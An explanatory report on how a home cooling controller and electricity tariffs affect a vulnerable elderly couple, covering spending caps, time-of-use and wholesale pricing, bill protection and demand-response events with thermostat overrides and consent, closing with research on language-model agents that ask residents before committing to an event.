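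A more detailed method, which scheduled every appliance in 15-minute steps, scored only about 34% in the same test because it supplied power when nobody needed it. A controller managing a tight budget should therefore not depend on a precise forecast of what people will do.

A spending cap is easier to explain than a weight and protects the household from a surprise bill, but a strict cap can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. With a cap of $120, a controller that held 26 °C without planning ahead would reach the cap after about 27 days and leave the couple without power for three days. Spreading the same money evenly would hold the house at 27.5 °C. This produces more degree-hours above 26 °C (1,080, compared with about 630 for the three-day cut), but it is much safer because the rooms never get close to 31 °C.

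Prepayment meters enforce a strict cap in real homes. *Temperature extremes exacerbate energy insecurity for Indigenous communities in remote Australia*, by Longden, Quilty and colleagues, uses a year of daily meter readings from 3,300 households in 28 Northern Territory communities. Of the households, 91% lost supply at least once and 74% more than ten times. A household's chance of losing supply was 1 in 17 on a mild day, 1 in 11 on a day averaging 34–40 °C and 1 in 6 on a day averaging 0–10 °C. For heavy users in the central climate zones, it was 1 in 3 on days of extreme heat or cold. A home may use a lot of electricity because many people live there, so an equal cap for every home would be hardest on crowded ones.

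The third option is to rank the aims and allow a lower one to matter only once the software has done what it can for those above it. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* supports keeping the aims separate. It treats health, affordability and sustainability as linked objectives that cannot replace one another. For the example house, a sensible order is:

1. the health limit
2. an affordable bill
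3. comfort
4. payments from the grid

The software solves these in turn. It first finds the plans with the least exposure above the health limit, including the expected exposure after a disconnection. Among those plans, it looks for ones that keep the bill within $120. On a 42 °C afternoon, cooling the house to 22 °C before the peak saves about 50 cents, or $15 over 30 such days, which would just cover the $14 gap. The software then chooses the most comfortable of the remaining plans, and considers grid payments last.

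The second aim is an affordable bill rather than the lowest possible one. If the software had to minimise the bill, it would allow any amount of discomfort to save one more cent. With a target of $120, it can stop saving once the bill is low enough.

Ranking aims may leave the lower ones with nothing. *Priority-based Energy Allocation in Buildings through Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2024) found this problem with a method that shares a limited energy supply among rooms in order of priority. When the limit was very low, the second room could use everything the first had left. In a poor household, meeting a strict health limit could similarly use up the money for everything else. The ranking should therefore be only a default that the couple can change.

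### When the limit and the budget conflict

Sometimes no plan meets both the health limit and the budget, and the controller should find out why. *Energy Poverty as a Structural Trap* describes homes that are too inefficient to be comfortable at any income. These homes need insulation or a better air conditioner, and a larger energy budget would mostly be wasted. If the household only lacks money, it needs a lower price or help with the bill. The air conditioner's running times can often show which problem a household has.

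The household then needs a short message with the figures. For the couple it might read: "Keeping your home at 26 °C this month will cost about $134, which is $14 over your budget. Setting it to 28 °C would save about $18, but that is warmer than health guidance recommends for people over 60." The message should come early in the month, so the household has time to act on it.

It should also offer ways to close the gap without letting the house get hotter. The couple's time-of-use rate averages 15.3 cents per kWh for steady cooling, so a flat rate below that would be cheaper for them. Some utilities offer bill protection, which limits what a customer can lose by trying a new rate. Low-income households in California can get discounted rates and help with past-due bills, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). A 15% discount would take $20 off the couple's bill, more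 than the gap. Barreca suggests that utilities pay extra assistance after hot weather, when these bills arrive.

If nobody replies, the controller still has to choose a setting. For a household that pays by monthly bill, it should stay at the health limit, because a $14 shortfall adds little risk and the couple can probably clear it in a milder month. If the home has a final disconnection notice or a prepayment meter, the controller should instead spread the remaining money to keep the power on, keep the home well below 31 °C and warn the residents several days before the credit runs out. It should also warn a named contact if the home is registered as vulnerable.

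In either case, the software should record the shortfall and keep it visible until someone resolves it. It must not raise the temperature to meet the budget and then report the lower bill as a saving. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* warns of the same problem in winter, when a system may count a dangerously cold home as successful energy conservation.

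## Responding to prices that change by the hour

A couple who expect to fall $14 short on their July bill have good reason to look for a cheaper tariff, and many tariffs that promise savings charge different prices at different hours. A controller can lower the bill by moving cooling into the cheap hours. The savings depend on the building as much as the software, and under some tariffs a few days of extreme prices can cost more than years of savings.

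### Cool early, coast, recover

Power companies run their cheapest plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. On hot evenings, people come home and turn on the air conditioning just as solar output falls, so each extra unit of electricity costs much more to supply than it did at noon. A flat price hides this difference, and a time-of-use rate reflects it only roughly because its schedule is fixed months in advance. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How Can We Improve the Efficiency of Electricity Pricing Systems* (2024) reports that time-of-use prices correlate poorly with wholesale prices in many places and periods. Under an alternative called critical-peak pricing, the utility announces a limited number of periods with very high prices when it expects costs to spike.

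Under any of these tariffs, the controller can pre-cool the rooms, turn the air conditioner off while power is expensive and cool them again afterwards. The table compares the example house with one that leaks heat twice as fast. Both have a 10 kW air conditioner and an indoor limit of 26 °C, and it is 42 °C outside.

| | Example house | House that leaks twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of holding 26 °C through the peak | $1.71 | $3.41 |
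| Temperature reached by pre-cooling | 22 °C | 24 °C |
| Time needed to reach it | 1 hour 50 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Time until the rooms return to 26 °C | 2 hours 15 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Saving, after paying for the pre-cooling | 51 cents | 23 cents |

The leaky house cannot reach 22 °C, because at that temperature heat would enter at 10 kW, the most the air conditioner can remove. Pre-cooling at full power for three and a half hours therefore lets the house go about half an hour without cooling. Insulation that halved the heat leak would save this household $3.13 a day at the average summer temperature in Phoenix, roughly fourteen times as much as pre-cooling saves on a 42 °C day.

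People in leaky homes can still cut their bills by going without. The University of Sydney's *How old housing and time of use electricity rates are leaving* (2024) describes a study of 3,145 households in and around Canberra, which compared the bills of homes that had moved between flat and time-of-use rates. Inefficient homes used less electricity on time-of-use rates and paid less. Efficient homes, which could have pre-heated their rooms in comfort, reduced neither their use nor their bills.

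Lee White, who led the research, suspects that people in the inefficient homes were turning off their heaters. The quarterly bills don't show whether they did, and households that change tariff may differ from those that don't. But homes with electric heating did reduce their electricity use, and a leaky house is hard to keep warm through a Canberra winter with the heater off.

### Who pays more under a time-of-use rate

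The most detailed evidence on vulnerable households comes from White and Sintov's *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups* (December 2019). They analysed a utility's summer pilot in a hot part of the southwestern United States. The utility randomly assigned volunteers to stay on the existing flat rate or move to one of two time-of-use rates, which differed in their peak hours and peak prices. The final sample had 7,487 households.

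White and Sintov used survey answers to identify six kinds of vulnerable household: those with low incomes, older members, young children, disabled members, members who identified as Hispanic, or members who identified as African American. They tested whether being put on a time-of-use rate changed bills and health differently in each group than in households outside it. They measured health by reports of seeking medical attention because of the heat.

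| Household | Bill increase compared with other households | Health and comfort on time-of-use rates |
|---|---|---|
| Older member | Larger | No worse result reported |
| Disabled member | Larger | More medical visits for heat |
| Low income | Smaller | More discomfort from heat |
| Hispanic | Smaller | More medical visits for heat |

Bills rose for every group on both rates. Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users* reports that older and disabled people were less likely to cut their peak-hour use or their air conditioning. Some may have had medical equipment running, and older people tolerate a narrower range of temperatures. On the couple's tariff, someone who uses electricity evenly around the clock pays 28% more per kWh than someone who avoids the peak entirely.

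Low-income and Hispanic households had smaller increases, but they may not have fared better. EDF's *How we can make Time of Use Pricing work for everyone* points out that these households reported switching off the air conditioner more often than others, yet their peak use fell no more than other households' did. EDF, an environmental group that supports time-of-use rates, suspects that old equipment and leaky walls forced them to give up more comfort for the same reduction.

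The study covers customers of one utility who volunteered for a single summer. It leaves out any savings in cooler months, and Sintov told Scientific American that the results might not hold elsewhere (*Switching to Renewables Can Hurt Vulnerable Groups*). The utility assigned the rates at random but could not assign age or disability, so differences between groups may partly reflect the houses they live in. With six groups compared on several outcomes, a few differences probably arose by chance. Households with young children, for instance, reported better health on the new rates, which is hard to explain.

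*California Statewide Opt-in Time-of-Use Pricing Pilot* (George, Bell and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a larger trial of eight time-of-use rates at three Californian utilities. More than 50,000 households accepted a payment to take part, and the utilities randomly placed them on a new rate or kept them on the old one. In the summer of 2016, households on the new rates used 2.7% to 6.1% less electricity at peak hours. Their average bills at two of the utilities rose by about $5 to $40 a month, depending on the group and the climate, and most groups offset only a small part of the rise by changing their habits.

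At the third utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, bills barely changed and some groups paid slightly less, even though its peak prices were higher than some of those elsewhere. Its old rate already charged more in summer. The other two utilities had replaced a rate that was the same all year with one that was higher in summer, so much of the increase in their customers' bills came from seasonal pricing rather than hourly pricing.

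The survey found no added hardship at two utilities. At Southern California Edison, some low-income groups reported more trouble paying, equivalent to difficulty with one more bill over the summer. Among customers there who needed air conditioning for a medical condition and were on discounted low-income rates, about 10% more reported seeking medical care because of heat under two of the three new rates. This resembles White and Sintov's result, but White and Sintov could not name their utility, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

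Engelman Lado, Chen and Amin (2025), in *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?*, explain in a theoretical model why results differ so much between households. If use falls in a straight line as the price rises, a household's gain or loss in each period is

gain = −(price change × usual use) + ½ × responsiveness × (price change)²

where responsiveness is how many fewer kWh the household uses for each dollar added to the price. Suppose the couple move from a flat 15 cents to their present rate and hold 26 °C all day when it is 42 °C outside. At the peak they pay 17 cents more on 5.3 kWh, and at other times 3 cents less on 26.7 kWh, so they lose about 11 cents a day. If the higher price led them to use 1 kWh less at the peak, the second term would return 8.5 cents. The same responsiveness at other hours is worth a quarter of a cent, because the benefit grows with the square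 of the price change. Being flexible about the laundry at noon hardly helps a household that cannot reduce its cooling at six.

In this model, having less money makes a loss matter more, but it does not turn a gain into a loss. If a dollar matters four times as much to the couple as to their richer neighbours, losing 11 cents affects them as much as losing 43 cents would affect the neighbours. Households also affect each other's prices, because when enough of them can cut their peak use, the peak price rises less for everyone, including those that cannot.

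A poor household that is out at work in the evening can gain from rates that vary with the time of day, while a retired couple at home for the whole peak may lose. This helps explain why studies that recalculate old bills under new tariffs disagree about the effect on low-income households. *Method for evaluating fairness of electricity tariffs with regard to income level*, by Covington, Woo-Shem and colleagues, reviews several of these studies. In Illinois, Horowitz and Lave found that hourly prices raised costs disproportionately for low-income customers. In Victoria, Australia, Simshauser and Downer found that most of the households that saved on time-of-use rates had low incomes, and a Texan study found no income group hit harder than another. The studies also cover different places and measure fairness differently. Covington and colleagues got the clearest results by comparing the change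 in the share of income that each household spends on utilities.

### What automated thermostats saved

Thermostats that respond to prices automatically could help people who have no time to follow them. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports the best field trial, run with ecobee in Ontario, where more than 90% of households already paid time-of-use prices. In August 2019 ecobee invited a random group of owners to switch on a software feature that pre-cooled the home and then raised the temperature setting by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) during the peak, from 11:00 to 17:00. Owners could set how aggressive the feature was on a scale from 1 to 5, with a default of 4. The analysis covered 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group, and the owners did not know they were in an experiment.

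Homes that used the feature raised their average peak setting by 1.7 °F (0.9 °C) and ran the air conditioner 88% less during the peak. They saved an estimated C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, or C$20 to C$27 over the summer. Ontario is mild, so savings would probably be larger in a hotter place.

Rooms were on average about 0.2 °F further from the owner's preferred temperature, counting only the times when a motion sensor detected somebody. In the third of homes where people were usually in during the day, the difference was 0.5 to 0.6 °F (about 0.3 °C). The other two-thirds saved the same amount of money with no measurable discomfort, because the cooling that the software cut was mostly in empty houses. A retired couple would be in the group that had all of the discomfort.

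Owners overrode the thermostat during the peak on only about 5% of summer days, and only 7% turned the feature off after enrolling. These overrides cancelled roughly the whole change in the setting. Blonz and colleagues conclude that most people accept a small loss of comfort for a small saving.

That conclusion may not apply to poor households. The study split its sample by how often people were at home and did not analyse income. The owners had bought a smart thermostat and agreed to share their data, and their homes averaged about 200 m². The study also assumed that each household's thermostat settings in July 2019 were the temperatures it preferred. If a family was already keeping its house three degrees too warm to save money, one more degree would count as one degree of discomfort instead of four. A utility that knows its customers' circumstances can analyse poor households separately.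 PNM (2026), a New Mexico utility, identified low- and moderate-income customers when it evaluated its 2025 time-of-day pilot.

About 80% of the invited owners enrolled, but only 38% of those gave the electricity rate information the thermostat needed, so 367 homes used the feature. A controller that relies on its owner to know the tariff will often optimise for the wrong one. In the Californian trial, 30% to 40% of low-income customers on some rates could not name a single peak hour.

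More sophisticated software has not yet done better. The Public Advocates Office's *Final Evaluation Reports of the Dynamic Rate Pilots* (2026) includes an evaluation of hourly prices that Southern California Edison tested between 2022 and 2024. Private companies trained machine-learning agents to schedule customers' equipment, mostly air conditioners, using prices sent a day ahead, so customers did not have to do anything. Only 38 customers took part, and the evaluators found no consistent or large change in their electricity use.

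Of the 13 homes with usable bills, four would have saved an average of 2.1% under the hourly prices, and the other nine would have paid 6.1% more in total. The evaluators suggest that the price differences were too small to justify warmer rooms. The agents also had conflicting goals, because customers still paid their ordinary time-of-use bill each month and saw the hourly result only much later.

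These trials suggest that households typically save a few dollars a month. Covington and colleagues cite earlier simulations by some of the same researchers in which adjusting the thermostat to the weather or to occupancy cut bills more than optimising against typical American time-varying prices did.

### Texas, February 2021

Griddy, a Texas electricity retailer, charged its customers the wholesale price plus $9.99 a month. In ordinary months this could be cheaper than a fixed rate. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies, and the state regulator held the wholesale price at its legal maximum of $9 per kWh for about four days. Griddy urged its roughly 29,000 customers to switch to another supplier as the storm arrived, but many could not find one that would take them in time.

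Some customers owed thousands of dollars within a week. One man near Dallas who lived on Social Security was charged $16,752. Griddy went bankrupt in March. A settlement with the state released customers from their unpaid bills, and the legislature banned household tariffs of this kind.

No controller could have handled these prices well. Suppose the example house stood in Dallas, with electric heaters that give one unit of heat per unit of electricity and an average outdoor temperature of −8 °C. Holding 20 °C for four days would take 672 kWh and cost $6,048, a quarter of the couple's annual income. Holding 18 °C would still cost $5,616. A controller that weighed discomfort against cost would switch the heating off if its discomfort penalty were below $2.25 per degree-hour, and the rooms would fall to about 2 °C within ten hours. A hard temperature limit would protect the couple from the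 cold but leave them with the whole financial risk, so the protection has to be in the tariff.

A cap on the retail price is the simplest form of protection, but it has to be low. At $1 per kWh, the same four days would cost $672, more than five months of the couple's energy budget. A price cap also gives less protection to a leaky house, because its bill still grows with every kWh it needs.

A limit on the worst month's bill works better. For example, the supplier could promise that no month will cost more than $10 above what the same use would have cost on a flat rate. The supplier would have to insure itself against high prices on the wholesale market, which it can do more easily than a household can.

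Southern California Edison's pilot used a third kind of protection, a hedge. Each customer bought a fixed quantity of electricity for every hour at the ordinary rate. The quantity was based on their use the year before, and the hourly price applied only to the difference between it and what they actually used. Suppose the couple need 5.3 kWh to hold 26 °C through a four-hour peak and have 4 kWh reserved. At $9 per kWh, the extra 1.3 kWh would cost them about $12, compared with about $48 for all 5.3 kWh without the hedge.

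The hedged quantity has to suit the household. In the pilot it was the main factor in whether a customer came out ahead, and a hotter summer or a new oxygen concentrator could push a family's use above what the hedge covers. The hedge also lets the couple sell back what they do not use. If they switched off for those four hours, they would earn $36, but the rooms would reach 31 °C. A controller that only minimised the bill would do this, so the household still needs a hard temperature limit.

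Paying households to use less electricity avoids the risk of a high price. Cappers, Spurlock and colleagues (2016), in *Experiences of Vulnerable Residential Customer Subpopulations with Critical Peak Pricing*, distinguish critical-peak prices from critical-peak rebates, which reward customers for using less than a calculated baseline. Customers who cannot cut back earn nothing but do not face a higher price. *Critical Peak Rewards* evaluated a nationwide programme of this kind with 2.7 million customers in the winter of 2023–24. Those who opted into events reduced their use by 23.1%.

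Some homes should not be on a wholesale-linked tariff, and software that recommends tariffs should not enrol them. It can check whether a household could pay its ordinary bill plus the cost of the electricity needed to stay within the health limit during a long price spike, at the highest price the market allows. In the desert summer, 20 hours at $5 per kWh would add $133 to the couple's bill and roughly double it. They already cannot fully pay their ordinary July bill, so the software should not enrol them, whatever the tariff saves on average. A 10% saving would be about $13 a month, and they would need more than 37 years of such savings to pay one bill like the one in Dallas.

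### Bill protection and shadow bills

Time-of-use rates have fixed prices, so they cannot produce a bill like that. But many utilities now place customers on them by default, and an extra $40 in August is enough to put a poor household in arrears.

California has some of the strongest safeguards, according to *How to make time-of-use electricity rates work for everyone* (Dell, 2026). Utilities there had to compare what each customer paid in the first 12 months on the new rate with what they would have paid on the old one, and credit them for any extra. The state also exempts many older people, people with medical needs and certain low-income households from automatic enrolment. Dell argues that everybody else should be able to leave the new rate without a fee, online, on paper or by phone.

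A yearly credit protects the couple's annual income but may arrive too late. If their July bill rises by $40, they are $54 short in August, and the utility could disconnect them long before the credit comes the following spring. The utility should therefore settle the guarantee every month, at least for customers with arrears. The protection also ends after a year, though older and disabled customers may be no more able to move their electricity use to cheaper hours by then.

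Shadow billing shows customers what they would have paid on another tariff. California requires utilities to provide this comparison for at least a year before moving a customer to a new tariff, and to continue it afterwards. A municipal utility in Groton, Massachusetts, used shadow billing in a pilot, and according to a later case study, it helped reduce peak use. The comparison matters because people misjudge their own savings. Sintov told Utility Dive that customers in one pilot decided whether to stay based on what they thought they were saving, and some stayed on a rate that cost them more.

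The calculation also has to be right. In Arizona, an online tool from the utility APS steered thousands of customers towards more expensive plans (Gerbis, 2019). A controller could compare plans itself, since it already records when the house uses electricity. It should also show the indoor temperature alongside the costs. If the couple switched off the air conditioner through every peak, a shadow bill would show that their cooling cost 20% less than on a flat 15-cent rate, but not that the rooms kept reaching 31 °C.

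Exemptions can also cost households money. Some low-income households would save on a time-of-use rate because they use little electricity in the evening, but people tend to stay on whatever rate they are given. An exempt household should still receive the shadow bill, so that it can switch if the new rate would save it money. Changeworks' *Supporting Vulnerable Consumers to Access Dynamic Time of Use Tariffs* (2023) found that a dynamic tariff is unlikely to bring vulnerable people in Britain much benefit unless suppliers provide storage, such as a battery, or guarantee the savings.

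### Efficient prices with payments to the poor

Many economists would rather charge everyone the true cost of electricity and give poor households money. A flat price makes people who use little at the peak pay part of the cost of those who use a lot, and it gives nobody a reason to avoid the expensive hours. Engelman Lado and colleagues cite Borenstein and Bushnell's finding that flat pricing wastes more than other common distortions, including the failure to charge for emissions. A lower price for poor households would weaken their reason to avoid the expensive hours, but a fixed payment would not. If the couple received $10 a month, it would cover the roughly $3 they lose on the time-of-use rate and leave them almost $7, and pre-cooling would still save them 51 cents on a hot day.

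Burger (2021) tested a version of this with meter data from more than 100,000 customers around Chicago. More efficient tariffs raised low-income customers' bills on average, but simple changes to the fixed monthly charge could reduce or remove the disparity while keeping all or nearly all of the efficiency gain. A fixed charge of $40 takes 2% of the couple's monthly income but 0.5% of their neighbours', so lowering it for poorer customers helps them without changing the price of an extra unit at six o'clock.

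In 2010 an industry white paper claimed that many low-income customers would gain from dynamic prices even without changing when they used electricity. Synapse Energy's *The Impact of Dynamic Pricing* replied that this did not mean most of them would always be better off, and that results from one utility might not apply to another. The couple would lose under their rate even if the average poor household gained.

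The stronger objection is that many households never receive the payments. The main federal programme reaches only about one in five eligible households, so the rest would face the higher peak price without compensation. Covington and colleagues also describe a "cliff effect", in which some people struggle with their bills but earn slightly too much to qualify. A payment also has to be large enough in the right month. Ten dollars would not cover a $40 increase in August, and it would not stop a house from warming up in 35 minutes.

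Burger's approach partly answers the objection, because it relies only on information that a utility can observe and nobody has to apply. It will still miss some poor households. But Engelman Lado and colleagues' result on shared flexibility suggests that there is room to be generous, since a peak price falls when enough homes respond, even if some do not. Utilities should therefore start the automatic credits before they raise peak prices. Until the credits reach most of the people who need them, households like the couple's should stay off hourly prices and join a time-of-use rate only with a monthly guarantee.

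## Demand-response events, consent and override

On a time-of-use rate, the couple can decide each afternoon how warm to let the rooms get, but during a demand-response event the aggregator decides, under terms they may have accepted on a phone two summers earlier. The health limit still applies. However, the aggregator earns money from the warmer rooms, and it may treat the couple's agreement, or just their failure to object, as proof that they don't mind.

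### An event from enrolment to payment

A household usually enrols once, often in the thermostat's app, and the terms cover every event after that. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, describes some typical terms. Austin Energy could raise the indoor temperature by 2 to 4 °F (1.1 to 2.2 °C) for three hours. Smart Savers Texas, run by the aggregator EnergyHub, could raise it by up to 4 °F between two and ten times a summer. In return, each event entered the household in a draw for $5,000 towards its energy bills.

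An event begins when the grid operator expects a shortage. The aggregator's software chooses homes and sends each one a start time, an end time and a new temperature setting. The home's controller should then estimate how long the rooms will take to reach the health limit. It should refuse the request if the air conditioner is failing or if the event could cut power to medical equipment.

Some programmes pre-cool the home before the event, typically for up to an hour. During the event, the air conditioner stays off until the rooms warm to a higher temperature setting, then runs just enough to hold it, unless a resident overrides the change. When the event ends, the air conditioner runs hard to bring the rooms back to their normal temperature, which engineers call snapback or rebound. The aggregator then works out the payment by comparing the home's electricity use during the event with its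 use on earlier days or with that of similar homes that did not take part. Some programmes instead pay a fixed sum for joining.

### How long the cooling can stay off

With the air conditioner off, the example house warms quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches the outdoor temperature. The time it takes to reach a limit is

time = (heat capacity ÷ heat gain per degree) × ln((outdoor − start) ÷ (outdoor − limit))

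where ln is the natural logarithm. For the example house the first bracket is 2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 10 hours. At 42 °C outside and with a limit of 26 °C, the cooling can stay off for this long:

| Temperature at the start | Example house | House that leaks twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 24 °C | 1 hour 11 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 23 °C | 1 hour 43 minutes | 52 minutes |

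Real events last longer than any of these times. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) found that the average event among 6,389 North American thermostats began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. Utility Dive reports that the average length had fallen to less than 2.5 hours by 2024. If the aggregator switched off the couple's cooling at 25 °C, the rooms would reach 28.1 °C after two hours, 29.4 °C after three and 30.6 °C after four.

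The couple would also remain exposed to heat after the event ends. After four hours without cooling, a 10 kW air conditioner would need another hour and three-quarters to bring the rooms from 30.6 °C back to 26 °C, so the couple would spend more than five hours above the limit. Cooling the rooms back to 25 °C would use about three-quarters of the electricity saved during the event.

The controller therefore has to release the home based on its temperature, whatever end time the aggregator has sent. It also needs a margin. At 26 °C the house is warming by 1.6 °C an hour, so a five-minute delay before the compressor restarts adds little heat, but a sensor that reads half a degree low matters a good deal. Releasing the home at 25.5 °C cuts the allowance from 36 minutes to 18.

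Most programmes raise the thermostat setting but still let the air conditioner restart, which is safer than shutting it off completely. The next table compares four ways of running a three-hour event in the example house, which would otherwise stay at 25 °C.

| Plan | Warmest the rooms get | Electricity avoided during the event |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling off throughout | 29.4 °C | 4.3 kWh |
| Setting raised by 4 °F | 27.2 °C | 2.3 kWh |
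| Setting raised to the 26 °C limit | 26 °C | 1.1 kWh |
| Pre-cooling to 23 °C, then the 26 °C limit | 26 °C | 2.5 kWh |

Without pre-cooling, the aggregator gets only about half of what a 4 °F change would deliver, because of the health limit. With pre-cooling, the couple's house delivers slightly more than the 4 °F change would and never gets too warm. Pre-cooling takes about 55 minutes and 1.7 kWh of extra electricity. If the event starts at four o'clock, when the couple's peak price begins, they would still save about 34 cents on the bill, not counting any payment.

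Field results for pre-cooling are less encouraging. In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested price-responsive thermostats in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. In the summer of 2025, pre-cooling raised the average reduction over three hours only from 0.60 to 0.77 kW. Slightly more people opted out on days with pre-cooling, and interviewees noticed the heat more after their home had been cold. The sample was small, but the results suggest the couple may well dislike a three-degree swing.

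The calculation also changes if the couple already keep the house at 28 °C to save money. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) notes that people who conserve energy may already be at the edge of their comfort zone, so an event can cause them extreme discomfort. A 4 °F rise would take this house past 30 °C. Because the house is already above the health limit, its allowance for an event is zero.

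### Who overrides

Estimates of how often people override vary widely. The 2021 analysis of 6,389 thermostats put the rate at 12.9%, and the aggregators lost a similar share of the expected reduction. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports that ecobee users overrode 35% of events. The programmes, weather and definitions differ, so neither figure reliably predicts the rate in a new programme.

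Override rates varied with outdoor temperature, event length, how often people normally changed their settings and their earlier experience of events. In *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 households, people in semi-detached homes generally overrode the most. Past overrides also helped to predict later ones.

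People react faster when they are more uncomfortable. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, a model built from 27,764 thermostats, people made a 2 °F correction after about 30 minutes on average and an 8 °F correction after about 15. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites research in which people overrode for comfort and also to control their expenses, the timing of their activities at home or their own lives.

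Long events can increase electricity use because people override them. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, in *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, modelled 403 thermostats in a Southern Californian programme and found that overrides halved the savings in cooling electricity. After 160 minutes, the homes used more electricity than if nobody had enrolled. An override makes the air conditioner cool a house that has warmed up, and Bourg and colleagues found that people who opted out tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond its earlier setting. Aggregators therefore have their own reasons to keep events short.

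It is hard to tell whether poor households override less. For one brand of thermostat, Bourg and colleagues found no significant difference in override rates between areas designated as low-income and other areas. For the other brand, they had too few homes to compare. The designation came from a state index that includes pollution, so it does not identify which households were short of money.

### Why silence is weak evidence of comfort

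Most residents do not override most events, but we cannot infer from this that the events suit them. Blonz and colleagues drew a similar inference from their Ontario trial, but its participants had chosen the feature themselves. A retired person in a warm back bedroom may be asleep, may not notice the heat, or may not have the app.

Some people never find out that an event is happening. In interviews with nine residents from Bourg and colleagues' test, none of those who had received a newly installed thermostat reported seeing the notices on the device or in the app. In many programmes, overriding forfeits the payment. Utilities also remove customers who opt out too often, which gives the remaining customers a reason to put up with the heat. Removing these customers also lowers the measured override rate, because the people who objected are no longer in the data.

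The best evidence that overrides depend on more than comfort comes from California's 2022 heatwave. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, used ecobee thermostat data from ten consecutive days when the grid operator asked the public to save electricity. During the first six days, homes in automated programmes raised their cooling settings by an average of only 0.4 °F in response to events, partly because many residents overrode them. On 6 September the state sent an emergency alert to 27 million mobile phones, warning of possible power cuts. Overrides then fell sharply and the average response rose to 1.1 °F (0.6 °C). The rooms were no more comfortable, but people put up with them because they were worried about a blackout.

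Anderson and colleagues estimate that the appeals and events brought net benefits of $69.8 million, mainly by avoiding blackouts, which would also have left vulnerable people without cooling. But they also cite He and Tanaka, who found that an energy-saving campaign after Japan's nuclear accident increased temperature-related deaths. California's alert asked people to turn off nonessential power "if health allows", but older people often don't know when heat is harming them.

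### A reassuring trial and two bad afternoons

The largest experiment on emergency events in hot weather took place in southwestern China in the summer of 2019, when daily highs exceeded 35 °C. *Incentive based emergency demand response effectively reduces peak load during heatwave* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which was run with the state grid company and covered 205,129 households. On six days, a randomly chosen group received a morning text message inviting them to use less electricity between 8:00 and 9:30 that evening. Those who replied to confirm could earn a bill credit of ¥1 (about 14 US cents) for each kWh they saved compared with the evening before. Nobody adjusted the households' appliances remotely.

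About 15% of the invited households confirmed they would take part, and doing so reduced their electricity use by 7.3%, or 0.11 kWh. This reduction did not fade over the six events. Households that did not reply showed no significant change. The paper's full title ends "without harm to vulnerable groups". Homes with older members saved 0.16 kWh more than other homes, and homes with children showed no clear difference from those without.

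The trial supports a narrower claim. Its rebate could not raise anyone's bill, but the researchers measured electricity use, not indoor temperatures or health. Older households may have saved more because they had more electricity use they could easily cut, or because they put up with heat for a small rebate. At the trial's rate, the average saving was worth less than 2 US cents per event. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to thrift among older people in Asia and warn that this thrift could lead them to overheat. The events were short, took place after dark and depended on a reply, so they provide little evidence about automatic three-hour events on a desert afternoon.

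The Texas case shows how automatic events can go wrong even at a moderate temperature. In June 2021, The Independent reported that a Houston woman had turned down the thermostat so that she and her daughters, the younger three months old, could nap, and that a remote adjustment then raised it to 78 °F (25.6 °C). The phone alert about the three-hour event arrived afterwards. Mulder, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes what was apparently the same family, who "woke up sweating" and whose thermostat had come with a home security package. Mulder rated the claim that companies had acted without permission as false because enrolment required somebody to accept the terms in an app.

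Both sides had a point, because somebody had probably given permission but the family did not know it applied that afternoon. The health limit for older people would not have prevented the complaint, since the temperature was below 26 °C. Sending a message before the event and asking the people in the house would have helped.

Residents in Colorado knew about the programme but could not leave an event. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the utility Xcel Energy locked 22,000 thermostats for hours on a hot day in 2022, after an unexpected outage. Customers had received $100 for joining and $25 a year. It was the first time in six years that they could not override, and some reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors. Such lockouts remain technically possible, because one of the two thermostat brands in Bourg and colleagues' test lets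 the operator block overrides, though the researchers chose not to use the feature.

### Software that asks first

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make it easier to explain each event and ask for permission every time. In *Conversational Demand Response*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues (2026) built two agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. One works for the aggregator and the other for the household. In their example, the aggregator's agent requests 3 kW between 17:00 and 19:00. The household's agent runs an optimiser with and without the event, then tells the resident what the home can deliver, what the rebound will cost and what the payment will be. It commits the home only after the resident approves.

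Exchanges took less than 12 seconds. The resident can also start one, for example to report a holiday. This proof of concept was tested with a simulated home and a battery, so it involved no real residents and no loss of comfort. When a resident refuses, the household's agent passes their reasons on to the aggregator, which needs to change before anyone uses the system in a home like the couple's. If a resident refuses because "my husband's breathing is bad today", the agent should tell the aggregator only that they refused.

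Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EnergyBridge*, built a benchmark that treats permission as part of the reduction itself. They separate three kinds of capacity:

- Physical capacity is what a home could cut within its comfort, safety and service limits.
- Authorised capacity is the part that the household agrees to.
- Delivered capacity is the reduction that the meter shows afterwards.

If 100 homes could each cut 1 kWh, but only 70 agree to and they deliver 90% of what they promised, the grid gets 63 kWh. An aggregator that sold 100 kWh based on what the homes could technically cut would fall 37 kWh short, and it might be tempted to block overrides to reduce the shortfall.

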